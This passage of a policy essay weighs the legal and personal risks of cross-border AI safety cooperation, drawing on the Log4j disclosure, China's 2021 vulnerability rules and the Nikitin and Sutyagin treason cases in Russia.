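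The lesson applies only partly to AI. The Soviet and American governments owned the weapons that Pugwash discussed, whereas companies build most advanced AI models, so a scientist who persuades officials may still have to persuade the developers.

The influence of the AI dialogues is similarly hard to prove. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Xi Jinping calling for measures to "forestall loss of control" of AI, a risk that IDAIS signatories had raised since 2023. The signatories may have influenced him, directly or through colleagues who advise the government. But he may have reached the view another way, and officials may have tolerated the dialogues because the message already suited them.

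### People outside the approved channel

Critics can object that approved dialogue leaves out those who most need help, and that the junior evaluator who ran a test and saw the result is the person least likely to attend. A government is unlikely to send someone it distrusts, and organisers who want to be invited back have a reason not to ask for that person. The IDAIS lists consist mainly of professors, institute directors and company leaders. They include some younger Chinese academics, but the only doctoral student named on them was studying in Zurich.

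Participants may also repeat official positions, whether or not they believe them. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* includes two people from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) in its full list of Shanghai signatories. Neither the Beijing nor the London statement names a company or model that has failed a test, and neither calls on governments to protect people who report dangerous results. The closest either comes to this is the London statement's call for mechanisms to disclose vulnerabilities.

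Government-approved dialogues can leave out scientists with useful views, as Andrei Sakharov's experience shows. Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote to the party leadership in 1967 to argue for an agreement with the United States to limit missile defences. Officials refused his request to publish an article on the subject. His view was close to the one American scientists had put forward at Pugwash, and it became Soviet policy in 1972. When an essay of his appeared abroad in 1968, the authorities removed him from secret work.

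Defenders of dialogue would reply that a channel limited to trusted people is better than none. It lets scientists compare views on a shared danger at little personal risk. They also get to know each other, so in an emergency a scientist in Shanghai would know whom to call in Montreal. A public demand to include a dissident might end the meetings without making the dissident any safer.

In the late 1970s, some scientists chose to limit cooperation with the Soviet Union instead. Soviet courts had sentenced Yuri Orlov, a physicist who monitored his government's human rights record, to seven years in a labour camp, and Anatoly Shcharansky, a computer specialist and campaigner for Jewish emigration, to 13 years of prison and labour camp. In 1979, about 2,400 American scientists pledged to restrict their cooperation. After the authorities exiled Sakharov to the closed city of Gorky in January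 1980, the campaign grew to nearly 8,000 scientists in 44 countries, by its organisers' count.

All three men regained their freedom in 1986, but it is hard to say how much the boycott contributed. By then, six years after Sakharov's exile, the Soviet Union had a new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted better relations with the West. Shcharansky left in a prisoner exchange and Orlov under a deal between the two governments, while Gorbachev telephoned Sakharov to tell him he could return to Moscow. The boycott probably helped keep their names in front of Western politicians, but it did not bring quick releases. It also hurt Soviet scientists who had no part in the arrests, including Jewish scientists who had lost their jobs after applying to emigrate and relied on foreign visitors for news of their fields.

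In 1980 the American National Academy of Sciences suspended its joint seminars with the Soviet academy, ordinary exchanges that the Soviet side valued, in protest at Sakharov's treatment. But the following year a committee of its members began meeting Soviet scientists to discuss arms control, a conversation that both sides might need in a crisis.

That example seems more useful for AI than either a full boycott or silence. A boycott works only if the government wants what the scientists are withholding, and foreign AI researchers probably have less leverage over China than Western physicists had over the Soviet Union. In the NeurIPS dispute, Chinese bodies were the ones threatening to stay away. A boycott also needs a well-known person to organise around, so it does not help an evaluator whose case nobody has heard of. Dialogue organisers could at least decide in advance what they would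 do if officials detained a participant, and which officials they would approach privately before going public.

### Topics that rivals can share

Even an approved participant has to know what she can safely discuss. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, considered four dangers of working with a rival. Joint research could make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival to catch up, expose sensitive information, or give someone a chance to do deliberate harm, for example by planting a hidden weakness in shared software. They then applied these to four areas of safety work:

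| Area | Work that is easier to share | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Verification (checking claims about a system) | Ways to confirm how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors could learn about hardware and security; a rival could build in a way to cheat |
| Protocols (agreed procedures) | A common definition of an AI incident | States could shape standards to their own advantage |
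| Infrastructure (shared tools and computers) | General software for running tests | A partner could misuse computing power or tamper with the system |
| Evaluations (tests of abilities and safety) | Research on whether tests are reliable | Testing techniques could improve a rival's model or reveal secrets |

Bucknall and colleagues judged cooperation to be easier on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations. Verification can often be limited to facts that both sides already know. Bucknall and colleagues compare it to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let rivals fly over their territory with sensors of an agreed resolution. Verification research could also support international inspection later. Protocols mostly standardize existing knowledge, so writing them doesn't require anyone to reveal secrets.

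Evaluations are harder for rivals to cooperate on because a good tester tries to draw out the most a model can do. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which improved performance on many tasks and was later built into some developers' products. Such a technique is as useful for improving a model as for testing it. Bucknall and colleagues do not conclude that rivals should avoid evaluations, and they think jointly written benchmarks carry limited risk of deliberate harm.

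They based their ranking on argument and historical examples rather than a measured record of leaks, and they did not compare the benefits of each area. Two of them also work for the Safe AI Forum, which has an interest in showing that rivals can cooperate, but their analysis does not simply favour more contact. They warn against several kinds of joint work that a dialogue organiser might like to promote.

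By these standards, the evaluator who found that a model could break into a power station has about the worst possible topic for a joint meeting, because her result combines an offensive ability with details of national infrastructure. She could instead help write a common procedure for reporting such results, covering who should learn what and how soon, without mentioning her own. Foreign colleagues would then know how to handle a warning if they received one, but they still wouldn't know about her result.

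The analysis measures risk to states, which can be quite different from the risk to an individual. Bucknall and colleagues suggest tests for false or biased content as a less sensitive subject, because such tests need not reveal anything about weapons or cyberattacks. In China, such a test may touch on politics, so the subject could end a researcher's career even if it worries nobody in an American security agency.

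## Reporting a flaw abroad first: Alibaba Cloud and Log4j

Software security already has a common procedure for reporting dangerous flaws, called coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the software's maker privately before telling the public, so that the maker can prepare a fix before attackers learn of the flaw. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese company, followed this procedure when he reported a flaw to an American foundation. China's industry ministry then reportedly penalised the company for not telling the ministry soon enough.

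People who find a software flaw usually set a deadline for making it public, because the software's maker could otherwise keep an embarrassing flaw secret by never fixing it. *Dragon Tails* (Scott, Bracket and colleagues, 2022), a study for the Atlantic Council think tank, describes Google's practice of giving a maker 90 days before going public, or seven if attackers are already using the flaw.

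### Chen Zhaojun's report

Log4j is a free component that programmers build into other software to keep a record, or log, of what that software does. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit. A feature added in 2013 let Log4j look up information on other computers without properly checking where it came from. An attacker could therefore type a specially written message into the chat in the game Minecraft, for example, and the server would run the attacker's code when it logged the message. American government analysts gave the flaw the highest possible severity score.

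The timeline comes mainly from the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), an American government investigation.

| Date in 2021 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 November | Chen Zhaojun of Alibaba Cloud emails the foundation a description of the flaw and a demonstration of how to exploit it |
| 29 November | The foundation begins reviewing a repair, in public view |
| 1–2 December | A technology company observes the earliest known use of the flaw, apparently someone testing Chen's demonstration |
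| 9 December | Chen warns the foundation that people are discussing the flaw on the Chinese platform WeChat; attacks follow |
| 10 December | The foundation releases the repaired version |
| 13 December | Alibaba informs the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, according to the Chinese government |
| 22 December | Chinese media report that the ministry has suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud |

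Chen probably did not leak the flaw. A Chinese security company had posted a partly obscured demonstration on WeChat, and the Cyber Safety Review Board thought it reasonable to assume that someone had worked out the flaw from a test version of the fix. The board could not confirm this, but it judged that Chen had acted responsibly.

The suspension was to last six months and applied to a platform where companies and the ministry share information about cyber threats. The South China Morning Post's *Apache Log4j bug* reports that membership counts as official recognition of a company's skill, so losing it could hurt Alibaba Cloud's business. The ministry published no statement. According to a second article in the newspaper, Alibaba Cloud said that its engineer had followed "industry norms" but that the company had not at first realised how severe the flaw was and had not shared the information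 in time.

### What the 2021 rules require

China's Provisions on the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products took effect nearly three months before Chen sent his email. Three government bodies issued the rules jointly in July 2021, as the lawyers Duan and Xie explain. They apply to companies that provide hardware or software, companies that operate networks, and anyone who looks for flaws or publishes them. Garrigues' *China sets new rules on security vulnerability of network products* notes that this last group includes individual "white hat" researchers, who look for flaws to get them fixed.

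The main duties and limits are as follows:

- Article 7 requires a provider that learns of a flaw in its own product to report it to the ministry's platform within two days. If the flaw comes from another maker's component, the provider must also tell that maker immediately.
- Article 6 encourages other people and organisations to tell the provider about flaws in its products.
- Article 9 stops finders from publishing a flaw before the provider has offered a fix, and from releasing tools designed to exploit it. During major national events, they need the Ministry of Public Security's consent to publish.
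- Article 9 also forbids finders to give an undisclosed flaw to foreign organisations or individuals, except the product's own provider.

Information Security Buzz missed that exception and described a general ban on disclosing flaws to overseas organisations. Chen could lawfully email the Apache Software Foundation because it was responsible for Log4j, but he could not lawfully have sent the same email to a foreign university.

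Many accounts also describe the two-day duty too broadly. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the rules required companies to tell the authorities about flaws within two days, and implied that Alibaba had broken them. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) said that companies and researchers had to submit every flaw they discovered. Lawyers at Linklaters, in *Report to whom?*, read the duty as binding only product providers, and the South China Morning Post wrote that the rules merely encourage companies to report flaws in other makers' software. Alibaba owns the Post, so the newspaper had a reason to prefer this reading, but the wording of Article 7 supports it.

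Chen had found a flaw in someone else's product, so his discovery did not itself trigger this duty. Alibaba may still have had to report the flaw as the provider of its own products, which probably had the same flaw if they contained Log4j. On that basis, the Cyber Safety Review Board calculated that the company told the ministry 17 days late. The press accounts may therefore have been right that Alibaba broke a mandatory duty, even though they misdescribed the duty.

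The ministry may have suspended the partnership under a clause in its contract with Alibaba Cloud rather than under the rules. An anonymous source told Scott and colleagues that this was more likely, and suspension is a natural penalty for breaking a partnership contract. ZDNet's *Chinese regulators suspend Alibaba Cloud over failure to report Log4j vulnerability* recounts that Chinese media also accused the company of failing to "effectively support" the ministry's work on threats and flaws, which sounds like a complaint about a partner. The American investigators asked the Chinese government about the sanction but got no answer.

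On the available evidence, the ministry punished Alibaba Cloud for telling it about the flaw late. This is only slightly reassuring for other researchers, because officials may consider any report late if a foreign organisation received it first.

None of these accounts mentions any punishment of Chen himself. In July 2022, after the six-month suspension should have ended, a Chinese embassy official praised the company, telling the Cyber Safety Review Board that Alibaba's discovery and its report to the software's provider were "worthy of recognition". Outsiders might never know if Alibaba reprimanded Chen or passed him over for promotion.

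### Whether Chinese researchers reported less

The American investigators worried that the case would deter other Chinese researchers from reporting flaws to foreign software makers. Scott and colleagues looked for an effect of the 2021 rules by counting the public credits that software companies give to outsiders who report flaws. Microsoft's credits to Chinese organisations fell from 59 in June 2020 to 11 in July and stayed close to that level. A statistical model based on earlier months and credits to other countries predicted an average of about 27 a month, and the actual average was 61 percent lower.

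However, the fall came a year before the government published the rules. It coincided with a draft law that may have contained an early version of the reporting duty, but most of the fall came from one Chinese security firm, Qihoo 360. The firm earned 691 of Microsoft's 1,090 Chinese credits before July 2020 and only 11 afterwards. Scott and colleagues think the more likely cause was the United States placing it on a trade restriction list that June, so American sanctions may have reduced Microsoft's Chinese credits more than the Chinese rules did.

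Some of those reports may still have reached Microsoft. Credits to individuals, organisations whose country was unknown, or nobody rose by a similar amount at the same time. Apple and VMware showed no significant change linked to the rules, and a fall at Red Hat, which distributes open-source software, had begun in 2017.

The study provides little evidence about the effect of Alibaba's suspension. Its Microsoft data end about 20 months after the July 2020 drop, only a few months after the suspension, and software makers often publish credits well after they receive a report.

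### Early warning and early access

The official case for early reporting is national defence. The Chinese embassy told the American investigators that companies should share information about threats so that everyone could respond better. With Log4j, operators could delete the vulnerable part of the software or block suspicious traffic even without a fix. If Alibaba had told the ministry within two days, officials could have asked hospitals and power companies to take these steps almost two weeks before the flaw became public. But they would have had to trust every one of those organisations to keep the flaw secret.

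Critics reply that a ministry able to warn hospitals about a flaw can also pass it to state hackers. Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in *Sleight of hand*, argue that China uses the reporting system to turn flaws into weapons. In an interview with The Record, Cary compared the system to a hypothetical American law requiring companies to report flaws to the civilian cyber-defence agency, with the CIA and the National Security Agency helping to run the database.

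Some evidence suggests that Chinese agencies want such flaws. Insurance Journal (2025) described leaked chats in which employees of i-Soon, a Chinese security company, discussed a request to the Ministry of Public Security for unpublished flaws discovered at a Chinese hacking contest. According to Infosecurity Magazine, researchers at the security company Recorded Future had earlier found that some publication dates in a national database of flaws had been changed, apparently to hide which flaws the intelligence service was using. But the contest and the database are separate from the two-day duty, and neither finding shows that a flaw from a company's mandatory report was used in an attack.

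Log4j does not settle the argument either, because it does not show what officials would have done with an early warning. The Cyber Safety Review Board examined classified information and found no sign that Chinese or other state hackers had used the flaw before 9 December, but Alibaba did not report it to the ministry until four days after that date.

Other governments besides China's may also keep flaws for their own use. When American agencies find serious ones, officials decide case by case whether to tell the maker or keep them secret for offensive operations. The Chinese rules raise a further concern because they require private companies to report flaws to the government before a fix exists.

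### Flaws in AI models

The 2021 rules deal with ordinary hardware and software, so how they apply to AI models has to be inferred. Linklaters interprets "network products" to include application software and systems that process information. A chatbot already on sale probably fits that description. The rules are less certain to cover an unreleased model, because the developer has not yet provided it to anyone.

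It is also unclear which AI failures count as security flaws. An error that lets a stranger read users' conversations almost certainly counts, and a prompt that disables a model's safeguards may count too. The ability the evaluator found, that a model can break into a power station, probably does not count, since the model may have no defect that a software patch could fix. Even if these rules do not cover her result, sharing it could still be unsafe because officials could treat it as a state secret.

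Two newer measures add little on this point. In October 2025 China added an article on AI to its Cybersecurity Law, promising better risk monitoring and safety supervision. Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, concluded that the article created no binding obligations for developers. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025) describes separate measures that took effect that November. They require network operators to report incidents that cause harm above set thresholds, such as a leak of more than a million people's personal information. Most operators have four hours to report, and some operators of critical infrastructure have one.

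A flaw that an evaluator finds in a test has not yet harmed anyone, so presumably it would not trigger the incident measures, though an attack that used the flaw might. A Chinese standards body has also published guidelines for AI emergencies, which cover data poisoning (corrupting the data that a model learns from) and tampering with models. According to AI Safety in China, the guidelines call on companies to notify regulators of significant incidents. They also deal mainly with responding to incidents, and contain little about severe risks from advanced models.

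Suppose the evaluator finds a prompt that disables the safeguards on her employer's chatbot, and that the 2021 rules treat this as a security flaw. Her employer would have two days to tell the ministry. The duty falls on the company, so she should tell her manager promptly and keep a dated record of having done so. She could not lawfully send the details to a foreign safety institute, because the institute did not make the chatbot. She would also have to wait for a fix before publishing. Developers cannot always fully repair this kind of weakness, so the wait could be very long.

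If she finds the flaw in an American company's model instead, she can probably report it to that company directly, as Chen did with Apache. The rules would encourage her to tell the ministry but would not require it. But if her employer has built a product on the American model, the employer becomes a provider and has its own two-day deadline for telling the ministry. A partnership contract like Alibaba Cloud's could create a similar expectation.

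The same prompt may also work on several companies' models, so telling the American company about its own model might reveal a weakness in her employer's. The rules would not let her disclose that weakness to a foreign company. She would need her employer's agreement first, and the employer might well refuse.

Telling the ministry and the foreign developer on the same day would probably protect the researcher best, but it could give officials a usable flaw before the developer has fixed it. A developer that receives a report from China should therefore work on the fix assuming that the government may already have the details. It should also ask the researcher before thanking her by name, because, as Scott and colleagues point out, public credit gives the ministry an easy way to identify someone who has broken the rules.

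The developer may not be free to discuss the flaw in detail with the evaluator who reported it. According to Linklaters, American export rules revised in May 2022 may require a company to get a licence before it shares information about a security flaw with a Chinese organisation linked to the government. An evaluator at a laboratory supervised by a ministry could send a careful report and receive only a brief acknowledgement, without learning whether the developer had understood or fixed the flaw.

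## Co-writing with a foreign safety group: Alexander Nikitin and Bellona

Alexander Nikitin, a retired Russian naval captain, signed a contract with Bellona, a Norwegian environmental group, and in 1995 worked as a co-author on its report about the radioactive hazards of Russia's Northern Fleet. He was more closely involved with a foreign group than Chen Zhaojun, who had emailed a different organisation. Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB) arrested Nikitin in February 1996 and charged him with treason. The St Petersburg City Court acquitted him in December 1999, and the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal in April 2000.

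Much of the record comes from Bellona, which had an interest in the outcome. But Bellona published the Russian courts' decisions in full, and its account of the main events matches the chronology in the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Nikitin v. Russia* (2004).

### A report that officials knew about

Bellona was founded in 1986, shortly after the Chernobyl accident, and started working in Russia in 1989. Local authorities supported its first report on radioactive contamination in north-western Russia, published in 1994. Before starting the second report, Bellona's staff told the Russian Navy's technical director and senior officers of the Northern Fleet about the plan. Co-author Thomas Nilsen testified that all of them supported it, according to a summary by Bellona's legal adviser (Gauslaa, 1999). Nilsen also told the court that most of Bellona's money was private and that the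 Norwegian foreign ministry contributed 10 to 15 percent for the work in Russia.

The hazard was serious. Thomas Jandl, who ran Bellona's sister organisation in Washington, explained in *Secrecy vs. the Need for Ecological Information* that the fleet had retired about 130 nuclear submarines and that its waste stores along the coast were full.

Nikitin knew the subject well because he had inspected the safety of naval reactors for the Defence Ministry. When he retired in 1992, he promised in writing not to disclose secrets he had learned there. In February 1995 he agreed to work on the report for $1,200, and wrote sections on reactors and submarine accidents.

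On 5 October 1995 the FSB raided Bellona's office in Murmansk, searched Nikitin's flat and seized the draft. It questioned more than sixty people about the report, according to Human Rights Watch (1998). The navy's support did not protect the project, because the FSB judged for itself what was secret.

### Charges based on secret decrees

Russia's December 1993 constitution required a federal law to list the country's state secrets. It also invalidated unpublished rules affecting citizens' rights and banned retroactive punishment. But the secrets law, passed earlier that year, named only the kinds of information that could be secret. The president did not approve a list until 30 November 1995, about two months after Nikitin had finished writing. Even the lower house of parliament complained, three weeks after the raid, that the missing list left law enforcement without a legal basis.

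The FSB relied on experts from the military's General Staff, who decided what was secret by consulting two Defence Ministry decrees. Both decrees were secret, and the ministry issued the second in August 1996, when Nikitin was already in jail. His lawyers first saw the decrees when the trial opened in October 1998, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Accused former navy officer suffers legal setback*. One expert told the court that the military's system had worked well for decades, but "now the law has messed things up", as Gauslaa reported.

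Some prosecutors also objected to the decrees. In January 1997 a deputy prosecutor general ordered the FSB to stop basing the charges on secret legislation, but the FSB ignored him and kept rewriting the charges. Amnesty International UK counted eight indictments before the acquittal.

The City Court's verdict, which Bellona published in English as *Nikitin case* (2000), rejected this approach. The court found that Russia had no lawful definition of a state secret between 12 December 1993 and 30 November 1995. The FSB therefore had no legal basis for calling Nikitin's material secret, even if the military considered it secret.

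### Public sources and environmental hazards

Nikitin also argued that the information was already public. At the first trial, in October 1998, Judge Sergei Golets went through the disputed points and asked him for a source for each. For the submarine K-131, Nikitin produced a newspaper cutting and a brochure from 1993. Engesæth (1998), who reported on the hearing for Bellona, complained that Nikitin had to prove his innocence point by point because neither the prosecutors nor their experts had checked his sources. The court then sent the case back for further investigation, partly because those checks had not been done.

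When the trial resumed in November 1999, the experts estimated that 60 to 70 percent of what Nikitin had contributed came from open sources and said he could not have found the rest there. They also said public availability was irrelevant, because only the Defence Ministry could declassify information. The court read the literature itself and found that a naval magazine and a book had already described a reactor cooling system that the experts considered secret. Other books had covered the accidents on two of the submarines in detail.

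However, the court did not trace every detail to a public source. In August 1995 Nikitin had used his old officer's card to visit the Naval Academy, where a lecturer showed him top-secret books on submarine accidents. He copied some information into a notebook. He first told investigators that some of the report came from the lecturer's books, but at the trial he said he had used open sources or had known the information was publicly available. The court excluded the notebook because the FSB investigator who seized it had no authority to search the flat. The verdict does not fully support Gauslaa's statement that Nikitin had proved his material came from open sources.

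Nikitin's other main argument was that the government could not lawfully keep environmental hazards secret. The secrets law forbade officials to classify information about the environment, or about accidents that endangered people's health and safety. A St Petersburg environmental committee had reported that the accident section had nothing to do with ecology, but the court noted that the committee had no authority to make such assessments. The court accepted Nikitin's argument together with the point about the missing list, and held that a citizen could treat information about such accidents as lawful to share unless it appeared on a published list of secrets.

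The Supreme Court upheld the verdict for narrower reasons, as its decision, published by Bellona (2000), makes clear:

| Ground for acquittal | City Court, December 1999 | Supreme Court, April 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| No lawful list of secrets existed | Accepted | Accepted |
| Officials may not classify environmental hazards | Accepted, with the point above | Not discussed |
| The material was already public | Accepted for several items | Not discussed |
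| The FSB searched the flat unlawfully | Accepted | Accepted |
| The treason law of 1995 covered disclosure to foreign states, not foreign organisations | Not discussed | Accepted |

Bellona disputes that Nikitin escaped through a "hole in the law", arguing that the Supreme Court confirmed every point of the verdict. The court called the verdict legal and well-founded, but its own reasoning depended on gaps in the law that no longer existed. Parliament had added a list of secrets to the law in October 1997, and the newer treason article also covered foreign organisations. A researcher charged today could still argue that an environmental hazard cannot be secret, but she would have less support from the Supreme Court than Bellona's account implies.

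### What Bellona could and could not do

Bellona gave Nikitin much help that he could hardly have arranged from a cell. Gauslaa worked on the case from August 1996 and helped prepare the legal arguments. Amnesty International adopted Nikitin as a prisoner of conscience, the first in Russia since Sakharov, according to Jandl. The Council of Europe appointed a Dutch senator to investigate, and he criticised the use of secret decrees. In March 1998, 22 members of the US Congress asked Vice President Al Gore to raise the case with Russia's prime minister.

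Because the partnership was public, Bellona's staff could also testify about it. Nilsen gave the court a letter from a deputy nuclear minister as evidence that officials had supported Bellona's work. If Bellona had hidden its role, the same contract and meetings would probably have looked like espionage.

None of this prevented Nikitin's arrest. He spent ten months in detention, and for three years after his release he needed permission to leave St Petersburg. In May 1998 unknown men followed him around the city and slashed his tyres. After the Supreme Court upheld his acquittal, the prosecutor general asked its presidium, a panel of senior judges, to reopen the case. The presidium refused in September 2000, almost five years after the raid.

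The Russian authorities also opened criminal cases against Nikitin's co-author Igor Kudrik, the lecturer who had shown Nikitin the books, and Aleksandr Pavlov, who had written one of the report's main public sources. Kudrik left Russia and continued working for Bellona in Norway. Some institutions now offer a similar option through rescue fellowships. Bellona's foreign staff lost their Russian visas, but Jandl noted that the FSB had harassed only the two Russians on the staff.

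The report reached readers abroad because Bellona reconstructed the text after the raid and published it in Norway in August 1996. But customs officers seized more than 1,500 copies at St Petersburg airport that October, and the court that acquitted Nikitin still ordered 1,553 copies destroyed.

### How much depended on the courts

Nikitin's best legal argument changed little between his arrest and his acquittal. It had already persuaded a deputy prosecutor general in early 1997, so the delay had less to do with the argument's quality than with finding a court willing to rule on it. Frederic Hauge, Bellona's chairman, said that Western attention had not solved the case alone but had helped to secure a fair judge, according to the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe's *Briefing with Alexandr Nikitin* (2001). That seems plausible, although nobody can test it. The prosecutors and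 the FSB received the same attention but did not drop the case.

Gauslaa (2004), in *Prosecution's actions arbitrary and abusive*, credited the courts with resisting whatever pressure they faced. Other defendants were convicted. In 2003 a jury acquitted the physicist Valentin Danilov of passing secrets to China, but the Supreme Court overturned the acquittal a year later and a second jury found him guilty (RFE/RL, *European Rights Court Finds Russia Denied Physicist Fair Trial In Treason Case*, 2020). The arms researcher Igor Sutyagin also said he had used open sources, but a Moscow court convicted him of treason in 2004.

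By 2010, Nikitin already seemed unlikely to get justice if he were tried again, according to Window on Eurasia (2010), a blog that reported on a meeting about the case. A researcher arrested in Russia now also could not apply to the European Court of Human Rights, because Russia left the European Convention on Human Rights in 2022. Nikitin had applied to the court in 1999, partly to stop the Russian courts from sending his case back to the FSB indefinitely.

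Bellona's help was probably necessary, or close to it, but it worked because some Russian judges were willing to rule against the FSB. An outside partner can pay for a lawyer and keep a case in the news, but it cannot make the courts independent.

### Foreign agents and undesirable organisations

Russia has also made it easier to punish people for working with foreign groups, whether or not they disclose a secret. A 2012 law let the justice ministry label non-profit groups "foreign agents" if they received foreign money and engaged in political activity. Parliament later extended the law to journalists and other individuals. Since December 2022 the ministry has had to claim only that someone is "under foreign influence", not show that they acted for anyone abroad. The Wilson Center's *Russian “Foreign Agents” Scenario* reports that new designations rose from 16 in 2020 to 227 in 2023. Foreign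 agents may not teach children, and people who help them break the rules can also be liable.

The law on "undesirable organisations" is harsher, because taking part is itself a crime. People affiliated with such an organisation can face up to four years in prison, and those who organise its activities up to six, according to *The Kremlin Fears Academics Because They're Antithetical to Autocracy* (Borissova Saleh, 2026). Russia designated Bellona undesirable in April 2023. If Nikitin signed the same contract today, prosecutors could charge him without claiming that the report contained any secrets.

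On 3 March 2026 Russia designated the Russian-American Science Association (RASA), a professional body for Russian-speaking scientists abroad. By late May the authorities had also labelled its president, Sergei Erofeev, and two former presidents, Alexander Kabanov and Igor Efimov, foreign agents. All three had opposed the invasion of Ukraine since it began.

RASA was once close to the Russian state. It opened joint centres in St Petersburg, Tomsk and Kazan, and some of its members met President Putin to discuss research grants. The association stopped working in Russia in 2019 as relations with the United States worsened, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s Scientists Were an Asset to the Kremlin. Then They Became ‘Undesirable.’*. Its members must now leave the association or risk prosecution if they return to Russia. Borissova Saleh wrote this account too, and both her articles are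 opinion pieces in a newspaper that Russia has also designated, so they are hardly neutral. RASA's history still suggests that official approval may not last.

Designation also means that openness can hurt a researcher's defense. At Nikitin's trial, the signed contract, the meetings with naval officers and the named co-authors all helped to show that Bellona was not running a spy ring. But if the partner has been designated undesirable, the prosecution has to prove only that the researcher took part, and a contract, a payment or her name on the paper is good evidence of that. Colleagues who testify that the work was an ordinary joint project may help to convict her.

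### Recording public sources for AI work

Russia designated both the University of California, Berkeley, and RASA. A Russian evaluator who joined an AI safety project at Berkeley could therefore commit an offence even if its subject were harmless. Before anyone signs a contract, an outside partner should check whether the researcher's government has designated it or any other participant. It should check again before each payment and before publication. The partners also need to agree on what to do if a designation comes midway through the project. Removing the researcher's name from an unpublished paper might reduce her risk, but readers would know less about who did the work, and earlier drafts and emails would still identify her.

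Where the partnership is lawful, Nikitin's experience supports recording a lawful public source for each factual claim. He compiled his sources after the FSB had charged him, and the defence spent years trying to get officials to read them. An evaluator could save a copy of each source as she writes, noting the date and the passage she used. For a test on a publicly available model, she could record the version, where she obtained it and the exact instructions she gave it. The outside partner should keep a copy of these records, since the FSB took Bellona's background material along with the draft.

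The sources should preferably be official publications or well-known foreign works, because citing a local colleague's book can draw attention to the colleague too, as Pavlov's case shows. Nikitin's prosecutor argued that a source counted only if the report had copied it word for word. A careful record of sources might not satisfy such a prosecutor, but a fair judge could check it.

The record is also less useful if the researcher has read secret documents. Nikitin may have needed very little from the Naval Academy's books, but his visit gave the FSB a notebook, an entry pass and recordings of telephone calls in which he discussed it. An evaluator with access to internal reports should not consult them for a joint paper, even to confirm something already public. Her foreign co-authors should avoid asking questions that she could answer only from those reports.

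New test results are a harder problem because an evaluator may be the first person to see what a model can do, whereas the submarine accidents had already happened and other people had written about some of them. If she discovers at a ministry-supervised laboratory that an unreleased model can break into a power station, she has no public source to cite. She might be able to get a result with a lawful origin by using published methods to repeat the test on a model that anyone can download. But that model might not have the same ability, and officials could still object to the result itself.

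She would also have difficulty using Nikitin's argument about environmental hazards. Russia's secrets law exempted information about accidents and the state of the environment from secrecy, and a dangerous ability found in a test is neither. Before relying on a similar rule in another country, she and her partner would need a local lawyer to confirm that it covers a danger that has not yet harmed anyone.

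## Hidden sponsors and suspect partners

Nikitin could tell a court who his foreign partner was and where most of its money came from, which helped him win an acquittal. A researcher is worse off if she cannot find out who is behind an offer of work. She can also be in danger if an honest partner is connected with someone who has become an enemy of her government.

### Igor Sutyagin and Alternative Futures

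Igor Sutyagin headed a department on military policy at the Institute of the USA and Canada, part of the Russian Academy of Sciences. In 1998 he began supplying paid reports on Russian military subjects to Alternative Futures, a consultancy based in Britain. The FSB detained him in October 1999 and charged him with treason in the form of espionage. It claimed that the two people he met from the consultancy worked for American intelligence.

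The European Court of Human Rights' *Sutyagin v. Russia* (2011) sets out both sides' accounts. Sutyagin said he had used only Russian and foreign publications, which he listed for the investigators. The institute's director testified that Sutyagin had no access to state secrets there. The Russian government replied that he had drawn secrets out of his contacts in the Defence Ministry. It also said he had admitted on video that he knew his customers were foreign agents, and had said he carried on because he needed the money.

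The charges changed over time. In September 2000 they covered 38 topics and seven meetings in Birmingham, London, Budapest and Brussels. A regional court found in December 2001 that most of the charges were too vague to judge, and that the experts had relied on a secret Defence Ministry decree of August 1996, as in Nikitin's case. But the court sent the case back for more investigation instead of acquitting Sutyagin, and kept him in jail. The next set of charges covered five topics, including Russia's missile warning system and the MiG-29 fighter. Military experts had said in 2000 that the material on two of the five could have come from open sources and contained no secrets, but a new group of experts now said the opposite.

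A jury in Moscow began hearing the case in November 2003. The court's president replaced the judge without explanation, and the trial started again in March 2004 with new jurors. The new judge let the defence show them the publications Sutyagin had listed, but she excluded the two favourable expert reports. She also refused to ask the jurors whether the information was secret or had come from closed sources. Her first question was whether Sutyagin had agreed to gather information for "a representative of US military intelligence" and had handed it over. Jurors who believed the meetings took place could not easily reject that description of the customer. The jury unanimously found him guilty, and he received a 15-year sentence.

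Sutyagin had roughly the kind of source list that an evaluator could keep for her own protection, but the judge never asked the jury where his information came from, and the identity of his customers mattered more.

Russia released him in July 2010 in a prisoner exchange with the United States. He first signed a petition admitting his guilt, but he says the circumstances of the exchange forced him to sign, and he still denies the charge. The European court ruled the following year that the unexplained change of judge gave him good reason to doubt the trial court's independence. It awarded him 20,000 euros, partly because Russia had also held him for too long before the verdict. Sutyagin said the ruling was just but came much too late, according to The Moscow Times' *Strasbourg Court Rejects Sutyagin's Spy Trial*.

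The European court did not decide whether he was guilty or who was behind Alternative Futures. If the consultancy was a front and he did not know it, he was risking the 12 to 20 year prison sentence for treason without any chance to refuse. If he did know, he had accepted the risk for himself, but his wife and two young children had to live with it too. If the firm was genuine, he needed someone who could prove it, and a consultancy that will not name its clients cannot do that.

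### The vaccination ruse in Pakistan

In 2011 the CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. It worked with a local doctor, Shakil Afridi, who ran a vaccination campaign as cover for an attempt to collect DNA from children in the compound. The Communication Initiative, a network for health communication, says it is unclear whether the CIA obtained any. American forces killed bin Laden in May, and the Guardian revealed the ruse in July.

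Pakistani authorities arrested Afridi after the raid, but his American handlers were beyond the reach of Pakistani courts. In 2012 a tribal court sentenced him to 33 years in prison, which an official later reduced to 23. The formal charge was helping a militant group, which he denied.

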